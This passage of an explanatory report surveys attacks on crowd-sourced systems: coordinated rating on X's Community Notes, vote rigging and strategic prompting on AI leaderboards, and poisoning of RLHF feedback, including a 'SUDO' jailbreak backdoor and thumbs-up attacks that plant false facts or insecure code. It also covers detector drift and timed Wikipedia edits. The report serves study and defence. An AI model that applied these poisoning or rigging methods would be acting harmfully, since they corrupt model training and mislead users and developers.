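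Selvam and colleagues helped develop this check, and X deployed it before they published the paper. The 1% in their cost estimate is only an example, and they do not report what share of contributors X asks or how well the check performed against their attack. The check can stop X from showing a note with artificial support, but it cannot restore a note that attackers have pushed below the threshold.

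X has other safeguards that the simulated attack did not have to overcome:

- Correlated-rater detection looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in unusual ways. X can ignore their ratings or recalculate the score without them. This would be most useful against an attacker who used the same accounts on many notes.
- Another check recalculates each score without the most active 0.1% of contributors. If the new score is too low, the note has to collect more ratings. Accounts used for many attacks could end up in this group, but ten accounts that had each rated about 100 notes probably would not.
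- A third rule requires at least four "Helpful" ratings from contributors with positive viewpoints and four from those with negative ones. This adds little protection because the attack already creates accounts on both sides. The four accounts in the tax example would meet the minimum exactly.

Contributors may also correct a bad note themselves. Once X shows a note, more people see and rate it, and the note may lose its status. In the simulation, only the attacker added ratings, so the results probably underestimate how hard it is to keep a bad note visible. But the simulated attack could also have been stronger. For example, the attacker's accounts could have built a reputation for harsh ratings, which would have given their later "Helpful" ratings more influence.

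Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, the company behind X, and Selvam used to intern on the team. The simulated attack is credible, because X has no obvious interest in exaggerating its product's weaknesses and outsiders can repeat the calculations on public data. The researchers' view that the safeguards make a real attack much harder is plausible, but it rests mostly on argument, and they have an interest in defending the system.

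### Hiding notes instead of promoting them

An attacker may want to hide an accurate note instead of promoting a false one. Accounts on one side are enough for this, since X won't show a note that one side rejects. Such an attack is often unnecessary, because many notes never gain enough agreement to be shown. In January 2025, 88% of all notes on X had not received enough agreement for a verdict either way.

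Truong and colleagues studied this kind of attack by running X's published code on simulated data, with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings. Because they had set the true helpfulness of every note, they could count the algorithm's mistakes exactly, which is impossible with real notes. Even when every rater was honest and neither side was polarised, the algorithm withheld 30% to 40% of the helpful notes.

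In the targeted version of the attack, dishonest raters rated notes honestly, except that they marked helpful notes leaning one way as unhelpful. When they made up about 20% of all raters, X's algorithm withheld every helpful note on that side, but notes on the other side were unaffected. Attackers could suppress 90% of the targeted notes by making up between 5% and 19% of all raters, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which side's notes they preferred to rate.

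For an individual note, these percentages are similar to the "fewer than ten ratings" in the study by Selvam and colleagues. The average simulated note had 92 ratings, so 5% to 19% comes to about 5 to 17 hostile ratings. Truong and colleagues needed so many dishonest raters because they spread them randomly over all the notes. On X, which has more than a million contributors, 5% would be over 50,000 accounts. But contributors can choose what to rate, so someone who wants to hide only one note can direct a handful of accounts to it.

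X filters out contributors unless at least two thirds of their ratings match the final status that the algorithm assigns. In a simulation where dishonest raters opposed all helpful notes, the filter stopped working once they made up about 12% of raters, because they had changed so many results that their own ratings matched. An attacker who lies about only a few notes could pass the filter with far fewer accounts, like the spam reporters who behaved well at first and then turned dishonest.

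Truong and colleagues suggest that X might detect a large campaign by watching for a drop in the share of targeted notes it shows, which fell from about 20% to 1% in the simulation. They warn that X would first have to know which way each note leans. The algorithm's own estimates can be inaccurate and get worse during an attack, so X would need an independent way to classify notes.

### Coordinated rating on the real platform

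The documented cases on X involve people trying to hide notes. The news site Indicator found that five accounts worked together during the 2024 British election to remove notes from posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservatives. They rated 97% of the corrective notes on 84 posts as unhelpful, and sometimes used identical text to argue that a post needed no note. An unusually high share of the notes on these posts disappeared.

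Five accounts could plausibly make notes disappear if those notes were only just above the threshold. But notes about politicians probably attract more disputes during an election anyway, so the five accounts may not have caused all of the disappearances. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, and said that some of their objections were correct.

Another campaign recruited people openly. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), an investigation by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes how Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, asked them to rate a note on one of its own X posts as unhelpful. The post claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. X had shown the note about three hours after a contributor proposed it, and withdrew it about 24 hours later. The investigators found at least 20 similar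 requests from this channel and another.

It is unclear whether the subscribers made the note disappear. Only those who were registered contributors could rate it, and a note attracts more critics once the public can see it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reran X's algorithm without some of the ratings that arrived after notes appeared. The results suggest that negative ratings from a small group of contributors with opposing views often help make a note disappear, whether or not anyone has organised those contributors.

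Political campaigns may also have tried this, though the evidence is weaker. The Federalist (2024), a partisan conservative outlet, quoted a user of the Harris-Walz campaign's Discord server who wanted volunteers to block notes they disliked. The allegation doesn't show that volunteers changed the status of any note.

Ordinary partisanship can produce the same result as an attack. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) examines a rumour that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. In fact, an automated news feed had updated the other candidates' totals a minute before his. Of the 60 notes that contributors wrote on posts spreading the rumour, 51 corrected it. X showed none of the 60, although the posts had about 25 million views and the notes had plenty of ratings.

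DiResta found no organised campaign behind the missing corrections and blames disagreement along party lines. If she is right, excluding fake accounts would not have made the corrections appear, because the bridging rule lets a large enough group of sincere contributors block a true note.

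## Votes and ratings on AI answers

Public leaderboards rank AI models using people's preferences between chatbots' answers, and developers use such preferences to train the models. Fact-checkers can test a disputed note on X against the evidence, but a preference between two answers may be a matter of taste. Without a correct answer to compare against, operators have trouble recognising false votes.

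On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer, and the site reveals the names and adds the vote to a public ranking. The site picks the models at random, so a visitor who wants to help a particular model cannot ask for it. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking* that these rankings affect which models people use and how much publicity, funding and revenue the developers get, so there is good reason to try to help a model.

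### How choices become a ranking

Most of these leaderboards use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a score ξ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\xi_A}}{e^{\xi_A} + e^{\xi_B}}$$

A computer then finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable.

Suppose model A has won 60 of its 100 contests against model C, B has won 64 of its 100, and A and B have never been compared directly. If we set C's strength $e^{\xi_C}$ to 1, A's strength is 60/40 = 1.5 and B's is 64/36 = 1.78. The formula gives A a 1.5 / (1.5 + 1.78) = 46% chance of beating B, so B ranks first.

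Now an attacker who wants A to win casts seven false votes for C over B. B's strength falls to 64/43 = 1.49, and A takes first place although none of the seven votes involved A.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard preference learning amounts to the Borda count, an old voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival a voter ranks lower. Voters can exploit this rule by ranking their favourite's strongest rival below candidates they like less, as the seven votes did with B.

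### Finding out which model wrote an answer

An attacker first has to work out which anonymous answer came from which model. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) asked models "Who are you?", and more than 90% of each model's answers gave its name or its developer's. Chatbot Arena already discarded votes on answers that mentioned a model's name, but an attacker might get around this by asking for the name in coded form.

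The team's other method identified a model from its answers without the model having to name itself. They sent each prompt to 22 models 50 times, counted how often each word appeared in every answer, and trained a simple classifier to separate the target model's answers from the rest. With the best prompts, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time for most models. Questions about mathematics or in languages other than English worked particularly well. Using only the length of an answer, a classifier was right roughly 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

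A developer who wants to promote its own model can recognize that model's answers more easily. It can log everything the model writes and check each answer against the log, or hide a statistical watermark in the text.

### How many votes it takes

Huang and colleagues then simulated the attack on records of 1.7 million real votes. The attacker voted on a pair only when the classifier detected the target. These are some of the results for models on the leaderboard in 2024. An interaction is one prompt, with or without a vote.

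| Model | Change in rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| GPT-4o | 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The paper says that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but two of its results exceed that, including the one for GPT-4o. GPT-4o already had 77,509 votes, so each new vote counted for less. Models near the bottom of the ranking had only a few thousand votes and were much easier to move.

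Because of random assignment, the attacker saw about 65 pairs for every one that contained the target, which explains the gap between the last two columns. This did not stop the attack, because skipping a pair took almost no effort, but it made the attacker much easier to detect for an operator who counts prompts as well as votes.

The vote column probably understates the attacker's activity. The simulated classifier wrongly detected the target 5% of the time. Over 45,000 interactions, that would produce about 2,200 mistaken votes, far more than the 696 in the table. The mistaken votes would be spread over many other models and mostly cancel out.

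The attack also depends on how well the attacker can identify the models behind the answers. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that two of their strategies achieved nothing when the attacker could not identify the models in half the pairs. A strategy that also used votes on other models worked better.

### Raising the price of a false vote

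Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack with N interactions as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

where m is the number of interactions the site allows per account. Building the classifier costs about $440. If the site had no defences, one account would be enough and each interaction would be nearly free, so the whole attack would cost little more than that.

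If the site limited each account to 50 interactions, the attacker in the first row of the table would need 900 accounts. The site could also ignore votes on previously used prompts. The attacker would then need a new prompt and a new classifier for each interaction, which would cost about $2.20 each time, or $99,000 for 45,000 interactions. Ignoring repeated prompts would not deter a developer whose model carries a watermark, because the watermark identifies the model on any prompt.

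The operator can also look for unusual voters. Someone who always votes for one model and picks at random between the others soon stands out. But an attacker can avoid detection by voting for the higher-ranked model whenever the target model is absent, as an average visitor tends to do. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest publishing a slightly wrong ranking, so that anyone who copies it votes differently from honest visitors. In their tests, larger errors in the published ranking exposed attackers more reliably, but they also made the ranking less useful to readers.

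The team reported the weakness to Chatbot Arena in August 2024 and worked with its developers on a response. By January 2025 the site had bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users, and was adding logins and reCAPTCHA. The developers said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

### Sincere votes on selected prompts

All these checks look for people who vote dishonestly or unusually often. Fleisig and colleagues describe *strategic prompting*, a way to promote a model using only honest votes. The attacker chooses prompts on which the favoured model does well, then votes for whichever answer is better.

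Suppose model A beats model B in 40% of English contests and 70% of Croatian ones. After 1,000 English contests, A has 400 wins and B has 600. If an attacker adds a little over 500 Croatian prompts and judges every answer fairly, A overtakes B. The attacker does not need to know which model wrote which answer, so hiding the models' names does not prevent this.

The team tested this on about 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models. For each model, they found the language in which it ranked highest, then added up to 10,000 copies of existing contests in that language. Adding Hungarian contests raised Reka Core from 33rd to 18th place, and adding Croatian ones raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 38th to 23rd. Adding as few as 500 prompts changed some ranks.

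These figures probably overstate what a real attacker could do. The study included any language with at least 20 contests, and 20 contests contain only 40 answers, fewer than one for each model. A model could top the ranking in such a language after one or two lucky wins, and copying those contests thousands of times would then give it a high score. A real attacker would have to collect new votes, and the lucky wins would not continue. The study's analysis fits this explanation, since models tended to rise further when their best language had fewer contests.

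But luck can't account for the whole effect. Models still rose by up to 14 places when the team divided the prompts by whether they involved mathematics, creativity, complexity or specialist knowledge, which presumably left more contests in each group. An unusual number of creative prompts would also be harder to notice than an unusual number of Hungarian ones.

In the same study, a program that cast false votes, choosing the most helpful one for its target model on each random pair, raised models by up to 20 places with no more than 10,000 votes. A much simpler rule, which votes for the target if it is present and otherwise for the worse model, raised models by up to 15 places and put 15 models into the top five. Rises of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes.

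Fleisig and colleagues had the attacker vote on every pair, so their votes are comparable to interactions in the earlier simulation by Huang and colleagues. Measured by interactions, the earlier attacks used 2.6% of the total to move from second to first place and 12% to move from fifth. Comparing only votes makes the attacker here seem to need a far larger share, because 696 votes out of 1.7 million were enough to reach first place in the earlier simulation.

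Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed to move a model up a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to the leaderboard's total votes. LMArena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so a rise of two or three places might take 100,000 false ones. Its smaller rankings, such as those for code and search, are easier targets because they have only about as many votes as the researchers' test data. The team did not test attacks on a live leaderboard, for ethical reasons, and their main results for false votes assume that the attacker can identify the models. Their own methods identified open models with over 80% precision in most cases, but precision was only 40% to 50% for commercial models, where guessing would give 25%.

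### Extra models and a different count

Developers can also manipulate a ranking by submitting extra models. If model A usually beats model C, and C usually beats A's rival B, entering copies of C gives A more wins and B more losses. Adding ten copies of the best choice of C raised one model from 19th to fourth, though most models gained between one and seven places. Combining copies with selected prompts moved one model up 45 places.

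The simplest remedy is to stop anyone from submitting many similar models at once. Fleisig and colleagues also tested a different way of counting votes, taken from elections in Nauru. A voter's first choice there gets one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. Kiribati uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections, and researchers have documented insincere voting and the nomination of extra candidates there. The same tactics exist in Nauru but seem far less effective.

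In the version for leaderboards, a model's wins count for less the lower it ranks. With the best setting, adding copies raised a model by at most eight places, down from 15. But the average model's largest possible rise increased slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, and the new count changed the order of about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models when nobody was cheating. The team did not test the new count against false votes.

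One suggested defense against attackers who select their prompts is to group prompts by language or topic and give every group equal weight. A flood of Croatian prompts could then affect only the Croatian group. But equal weights would give small groups disproportionate influence. If Croatian counted as much as English and had only 20 contests, an attacker could supply most of the group's contests by adding 21. The operator would also have to guess which categories an attacker might use.

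A related proposal measures how similar contests are instead of sorting them into fixed groups, and gives each additional similar contest less effect. It exists only as a formula, and calculating the similarities may require a lot of computation on a large leaderboard.

Fleisig and colleagues recommend verified logins and a limit on how many pairs a visitor can skip, to make false votes harder to cast. The limit would hinder an attacker who skips 64 pairs out of 65. The operator could also look for people whose votes always help the same model, but would probably miss a group that shares the work or mixes in honest votes.

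### How ratings train a model

A vote on a leaderboard changes a model's reputation, while a rating in a chat window may change the model itself. The most common method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF):

1. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second program, called a reward model, learns to score answers so that the chosen ones get higher scores. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but each score belongs to a piece of text instead of a competitor.
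3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Some newer methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model to favour the chosen answer in each pair. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) works with single ratings, making an answer more likely after a thumbs-up and less likely after a thumbs-down.

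### A secret word planted by an annotator

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an early version of the threat, in which a paid annotator secretly wants the model to obey harmful requests. The annotator writes such requests, adds the word "SUDO" to each, and marks the more harmful answer as better. The annotator wants the trained model to behave safely until somebody types "SUDO".

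Researchers simulated a poisoning attack by flipping labels in a public dataset from Anthropic and training Llama 2 models on it. With 212 false labels, or 0.5% of the data, the smaller reward model's accuracy on prompts containing a secret word fell from 73% to 42.5%, so it preferred the harmful answer more often than not. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, so routine testing would not have revealed the attack.

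The language model was much harder to corrupt. The attack needed about 5% false labels, or 2,100 comparisons, to survive the whole process. One reason is that the attacker labels answers only for the reward model and cannot choose what the language model writes in the final stage. When the attacker targeted only requests about murder, 3% was enough, but the effect hardly spread to other topics.

Rando and Tramèr suggest that 5% may be impractical for a real attacker. They also assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer used the same prompts in both stages of training.

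### Inserting false facts with a thumbs-up

An ordinary user has less power than an annotator because users can rate only what the chatbot has said to them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed how an attacker can get around this limit. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and say one thing for heads and another for tails. For example, the model might say either that a "wag" is an African animal that likes apples or that no such species exists. The attacker clicks thumbs-up whenever the model gives the false answer.

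The team simulated 2,000 ratings, 10% of them poisoned, and used them to train an open model with 7 billion parameters. They then asked it what a wag was, without mentioning a coin. In a two-option multiple-choice test, it picked the false answer 51% of the time, compared with 5% before training. When the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to each coin-flip prompt, the figure was 65%. The model's general knowledge scores barely changed.

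A model guessing at random would also pick the false option half the time, so the first result shows that the poisoning reduced the model's confidence in the truth more than it taught the model a falsehood. Its answers to an open-ended question support this. When asked "What is a Wag?", the model still gave its original answer with 2,000 of its 5,000 ratings poisoned. With 5,000 of 10,000 ratings poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time.

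The attack worked better when it encouraged something the model could already do. After 200 poisoned ratings, 60% of the model's programs for fetching data from a cryptocurrency exchange switched off a security check. Insecure code of this kind is common, so the model's earlier training data presumably included plenty of it. The attack was much weaker when the model was trained with DPO instead of KTO, although the paper calls the results comparable. With DPO, the false claim about wags appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of free-form ones.

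### Does honest feedback dilute the poison?

In a test with false financial news, adding 100 poisoned ratings to 10,000 honest ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share. Rando and Tramèr concluded the opposite, after finding that two rounds of training on 3% false labels had less effect than one round on 5%. But a second round repeats the same examples, so this result is weak evidence of what would happen if an attacker supplied more of them.

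The result from Hillel and colleagues is plausible because most honest ratings concern other subjects. Nobody else asks a chatbot about wags, so no honest ratings contradict the attacker's, whereas in reCAPTCHA other users' answers contradict a false one. Honest users would presumably counter the attacker more on a popular subject, but the experiment did not include ratings that contradicted the attacker's.

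In most later studies, the attacker has more control than a user does. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) is a theoretical study of how few preferences an attacker must reverse to make a reward model learn a chosen set of scores. Its method can turn one poisoned dataset into another that has the same effect with fewer false labels.

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the attacker poisoned 10% of the preference pairs to make a model criticise AI whenever the subject came up. The attack succeeded 30% of the time with a Pythia model and 7% with a Qwen model. One possible reason for the failures is that DPO teaches a model to prefer one answer to another, which doesn't necessarily make it write the preferred one. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports more success with a small model that handles both images and text. With 8% of the preferences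 poisoned, the attack still worked after five rounds of training, and the model's accuracy on clean inputs stayed high.

### What developers do with feedback

None of these experiments tested a commercial chatbot's feedback system. Hillel and colleagues found that GPT-5 would follow the coin-flip instruction, producing the false statement 43% of the time, but they could not train it on the results. They note that commercial systems may have safeguards outsiders cannot evaluate, and say they contacted major developers about the attack.

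The main developer statement they cite is an April 2025 OpenAI post about sycophancy in GPT-4o, its tendency to flatter and agree with users. They use it as evidence that companies periodically update their models with user feedback and that doing so carries risks. The post concerns a problem that arose without an attacker, so it doesn't show how well OpenAI filters out deliberate poisoning.

The attack in its published form should be fairly easy to filter. The false statement appears word for word in the user's prompt, so a developer could ignore ratings on answers that merely repeat what the user wrote. The developer could also limit how many ratings each account can give on one subject. An attacker might respond with subtler prompts and more accounts. Weighting users by reliability, as paid platforms do, is harder here because two honest people can rate the same answer differently.

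### Why sincere annotators might exaggerate

Annotators may also misreport their preferences because they care how the model behaves. Suppose five of them rate how cautious a chatbot should be, and their ideal levels are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 9. If training settled on the average, the result would be 5.8. The fifth annotator could claim to want 25 and raise the average to 9, the level they prefer.

Real annotators choose between answers instead of giving numbers, but they can exaggerate similarly. Someone who prefers the more cautious answer in 60% of pairs can choose it in all of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this incentive to the Borda count, so annotators face the same temptation as voters in Kiribati.

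*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under one existing method, a single annotator who misreports could in theory make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. The annotator does this by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody actually cares about.

They also prove that if a method never rewards any of k annotators for misreporting, then in the worst case it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, or a tenth with ten annotators. The proof builds on a classic theorem that a voting rule immune to manipulation must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

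Their compromise is to estimate what each annotator wants for every feature and take the median. In the example above, the median is 5 whether the fifth annotator says 9 or 25. The method leaves only a small incentive to lie, which shrinks as each annotator labels more examples. It requires the model to be able to combine any level of one feature with any level of another, which may not hold if, say, more cautious answers are always less detailed.

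Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that two simpler rules also remove the incentive, if a weighted sum of known features can describe each person's preferences. One rule takes a separate vote on each choice the model will face and ignores how strongly people feel, so four people with a slight preference could outvote one who would suffer serious harm. The other picks one participant at random and follows that person's preferences.

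Developers could instead pay people to answer honestly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that encourage truthful answers even when nobody knows the correct one. Some of these schemes compare people's reports. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. A small fee is also unlikely to sway someone who stands to gain much more from changing the model.

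Fake accounts would weaken these rules too. If 20% of the participants are fake accounts, a rule that picks one participant at random gives the attacker control 20% of the time.

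## How the timing of false contributions matters

An attacker with few accounts can gain a lot by choosing when to use them. In earlier cases, accounts reported spam honestly before lying, or took opposite sides on Community Notes before agreeing on a false note. Attackers can also exploit the schedule on which a system learns by changing the data so slowly that each new batch looks normal, editing it just before the operator takes a copy, or flooding the system for a few days.

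### Slow changes that look normal

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied gradual drift in a detector that monitors a large computer network. The detector learns the usual traffic patterns on the network's links and raises an alarm when traffic departs from them. Every week the operator retrains it from scratch on the previous week's traffic, leaving out anything the detector flagged. The remaining traffic is treated as normal, so anyone who sends data across the network supplies examples labeled normal.

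To flood a victim with traffic without being detected, an attacker first sends junk traffic along the same route, adding more when the link is already busy. The detector learns that traffic on this route varies a lot, so the later flood looks less unusual. In one test, the attacker did all the preparation in a week and raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%. The share of floods that the detector missed rose from 3.67% to 28%, and an attacker who failed could try again a few minutes later. Raising the share to 50% took about 18% more traffic.

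An operator might notice such a sudden increase, so the researchers also tested a "Boiling Frog" attack, in which traffic grows by a fixed percentage each week. After three weeks, the detector missed half the floods with 5% weekly growth and more than 70% with 15%. Growth of 1% or 2% also worked but took many more weeks.

Removing flagged traffic before retraining did not prevent this, because the detector had learned from the previous week's junk traffic. At the three slower growth rates, it caught only about 5% of the junk. At 15% growth, it caught more at first, but after a month enough junk had got through to lower its detection rate to the same level.

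A slow attack eventually needs almost as much extra traffic as a fast one. With 5% growth each week, the links carry about 16% more traffic in the third week than at the start (1.05³ = 1.158), compared with the 18% increase needed in a one-week attack. The main advantage of going slowly is that traffic changes little from one week to the next.

The one-week tests used real traffic from Abilene, an American research network, but the longer tests used simulated traffic with no underlying weekly change. Traffic in the six months of real data changed so much that the detector did not work consistently even without an attack. The growth rates therefore show how drift affects a detector that otherwise works well. On a real network, the operator would also have to distinguish drift from ordinary changes in use.

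As a defence, Rubinstein and colleagues built a detector that measures variation using medians, which a few extreme values barely affect. Nelson (2010) reports in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* that a one-week attack with 10% junk traffic significantly degraded the original detector but only slightly affected the new one.

### How far an attacker can move an average

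In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how quickly an attacker can shift the average used by a simpler detector. The detector stores the average of past data, rejects any new value more than a fixed distance from it, and updates it with each value it accepts.

Suppose the average is 50, the detector rejects any value more than 10 away from it, and each accepted value counts for 1% of the new average. An attacker wants the detector to accept 100. It would reject 100 now, but it accepts 60, which moves the average to 50.1. The attacker then submits 60.1, which moves the average to 50.2. Each step adds 0.1, so after 400 values the average is 90 and the detector accepts 100. The attacker could reach any number this way.

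The attack takes much longer if the detector averages every value it has ever accepted, because each new one then counts for less. Let n be the number of values the detector starts with, and let D be the distance the attacker wants to move the average, as a multiple of the rejection distance. If each new value always has a weight of 1/n, the attacker needs nD values. If the detector keeps everything, the attacker needs at least

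$$n\,(e^{D}-1)$$

The table applies both formulas to the example, with n = 100.

| Average moved from 50 to | False values needed if each counts for 1% | False values needed if the detector keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 172 |
| 70 | 200 | 639 |
| 80 | 300 | 1,909 |
| 90 | 400 | 5,360 |

But a long memory also makes the detector slow to follow real changes. If honest values rise from 50 to 60, an average that gives each new value a 1% weight reaches 59 after about 230 values. A detector that averages all past values equally needs 900 new values to reach 59 if it started with 100, and 90,000 if it started with 10,000.

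Choosing more carefully which old data to drop does not solve the problem. Kloft and Laskov simulated a detector that replaces the stored item most similar to the new one, which might be expected to preserve variety. The attack still advanced at a steady rate, and faster when each item contained many measurements.

Honest contributions give more protection because they pull the average back. If the attacker supplies a share v of the data and the detector accepts all honest values, the expected movement of the average, as a multiple of the rejection distance, never exceeds

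$$\frac{v}{1-v}$$

An attacker with 20% of the data could therefore raise the average from 50 to at most 52.5, however long the attack lasted. The attacker would need 80% of the data to reach 90.

The 80% figure depends on the assumption that the detector accepts all honest values, which Kloft and Laskov call "rather artificial". Suppose every honest value is 50. Once the average passes 60, the detector rejects the honest values, so they no longer pull the average back. An attacker with slightly more than half the data can get past 60 and then move the average anywhere, so the 80% figure overstates the detector's security. The operator would see a sudden rise in false alarms, however, and Kloft and Laskov show that stopping updates to the detector at that point makes the attack significantly less effective.

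### Edits made just before a snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but AI developers train on periodic copies of the site, called snapshots. A false edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in it even if a volunteer removes the edit moments later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimates how often an attacker could time an edit to be included in a snapshot.

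English Wikipedia took snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs copied the articles in order of their ID numbers, which took nearly a day. Wikipedia published the starting time, and the pace changed little between snapshots, so if an article had been copied five hours after the start last time, an attacker could expect the same next time. Researchers estimated that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the copy on average.

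An attacker has to make a false edit to Wikipedia shortly before the snapshot is taken, so that volunteers have little time to remove it. In 18 months of edit records, about 32% of corrections took more than an hour. Without making any edits themselves, the researchers combined these delays with the errors in their predictions of when each article would be copied. They estimated that an attacker who chose the best time for each edit could get false edits into 6.5% of the articles in the snapshot.

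The estimate is low in that it counts an edit as a failure whenever the edit might have come after the copy. But it ignores bans and editing limits, which would hinder anyone trying to change thousands of articles. An attacker interested in one article with an average chance of success would need about 15 snapshots, or nearly eight months, to expect one success. They could improve their odds by choosing a rarely edited article or restoring the edit whenever someone removed it.

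Of 35 smaller Wikipedias in other languages, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Copying a smaller site takes less time, which makes it easier to predict when a program will reach each article.

Carlini and colleagues told Wikipedia about the problem, and researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind it, acknowledged it. One proposed remedy is to copy the articles in random order. The paper estimates that this would protect 89.5% of articles if copying took 24 hours and volunteers took an average of 2.5 hours to detect vandalism. The remaining 10.5% cannot be compared with the original estimate of 6.5% exposed, because that estimate deliberately counts doubtful cases against the attacker. The two figures therefore do not show how much random order would help.

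A related attack exploits the time between labelling and downloading. Some image datasets list captions and web addresses, but the images remain on other people's websites. If a site's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the image, while the dataset keeps the old caption as the label. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. In a local test with a dataset of 400 million images, replacing 1,000 of them made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. Six such datasets adopted a remedy for the attack.

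The six datasets now include a digital fingerprint of each original image, so that anyone who downloads one can discard images that have changed. Fingerprints would not stop the attack on Wikipedia, because the snapshot would already contain the false edit when the operator calculated them.

### The four-day campaign against Google's filter

On 22 September 2016, shortly after Google announced machine-learning software to detect abusive comments, a user of /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, urged others to replace racial slurs with the names of technology companies. The campaign, called "Operation Google", aimed to force Google to censor its own name. It could poison a classifier only if somebody labelled the new comments as abusive and the operator then trained on them. Otherwise, the substitutions would only help abusive comments evade the filter.

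Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues (2016) found in *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of 4chan's Politically Incorrect Forum* that on the first day, "Google" appeared on the board at more than five times its normal rate and "Skype" at almost twice its normal rate. By 26 September the burst was over, although both words remained somewhat more common than before. Use of the slurs these words were supposed to replace did not noticeably change.

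The campaign barely spread to Twitter. In a collection of more than 60 million tweets, its most successful hashtag peaked on 23 September at five of about 3.3 million tweets. This count would have missed people who used "Google" as an insult without a hashtag. Hine and colleagues did not test Google's software, so their study does not show whether the campaign affected it. They judge that the campaign succeeded mainly as propaganda, because the media covered it widely.

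The effect of a four-day burst would depend on how much other data the classifier was trained on. Suppose it was trained only on posts from the board, and "Google" appeared at five times its normal rate for four days because of added insults. If the training data covered only those four days, 80% of the uses would be insults. The share would fall to 35% if the data covered 30 days, and to about 4% if it covered a year.

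### How often to retrain

A classifier trained on the last 30 days of data would be more up to date than one trained on the last year, but more vulnerable to a short campaign of false contributions. It would also recover sooner, because the false examples would leave its training data within a month. Traffic maps are an extreme case, because false speeds expire within half an hour.

Retraining less often slows gradual drift. In the network experiment, the attacker advanced by one step each time the operator retrained the detector. With monthly retraining, three steps of 5% would take about three months instead of three weeks. An attacker could take larger steps, but those would be easier to notice. However, monthly retraining could leave the detector up to a month out of date.

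Infrequent retraining prolongs the effect of a well-timed edit. If a developer trains a model on one snapshot and doesn't retrain it for a year, an edit that lasted five minutes on the website can influence the model for the whole year. Randomizing snapshot dates would make such edits harder to time without making the data older on average.

### Holding contributions back

An operator can also wait before using new contributions. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia make a provisional copy of each article, wait, and then apply any corrections trusted editors have made in the meantime. They estimate that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism corrected from 50% to 90%. The corrections have to come from trusted editors because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete accurate text.

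A one-day delay matters little when snapshots can be 19 days apart, but it would make a live traffic map useless. An operator can reduce this problem by using new reports immediately for short-lived decisions and delaying only their addition to the training data. For example, a traffic map could show a reported jam at once but wait a week before adding it to the road's history.

Waiting to use contributed labels helps only if somebody is likely to discover the false ones in the meantime. A week's delay would have given an operator time to notice Operation Google, which its organisers announced publicly and which faded within days. The same delay would do little against gradual drift, because each batch still looks normal a week later. Waiting can also make a false label look more credible, as happened with copied antivirus verdicts.

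### Keeping a frozen reference set

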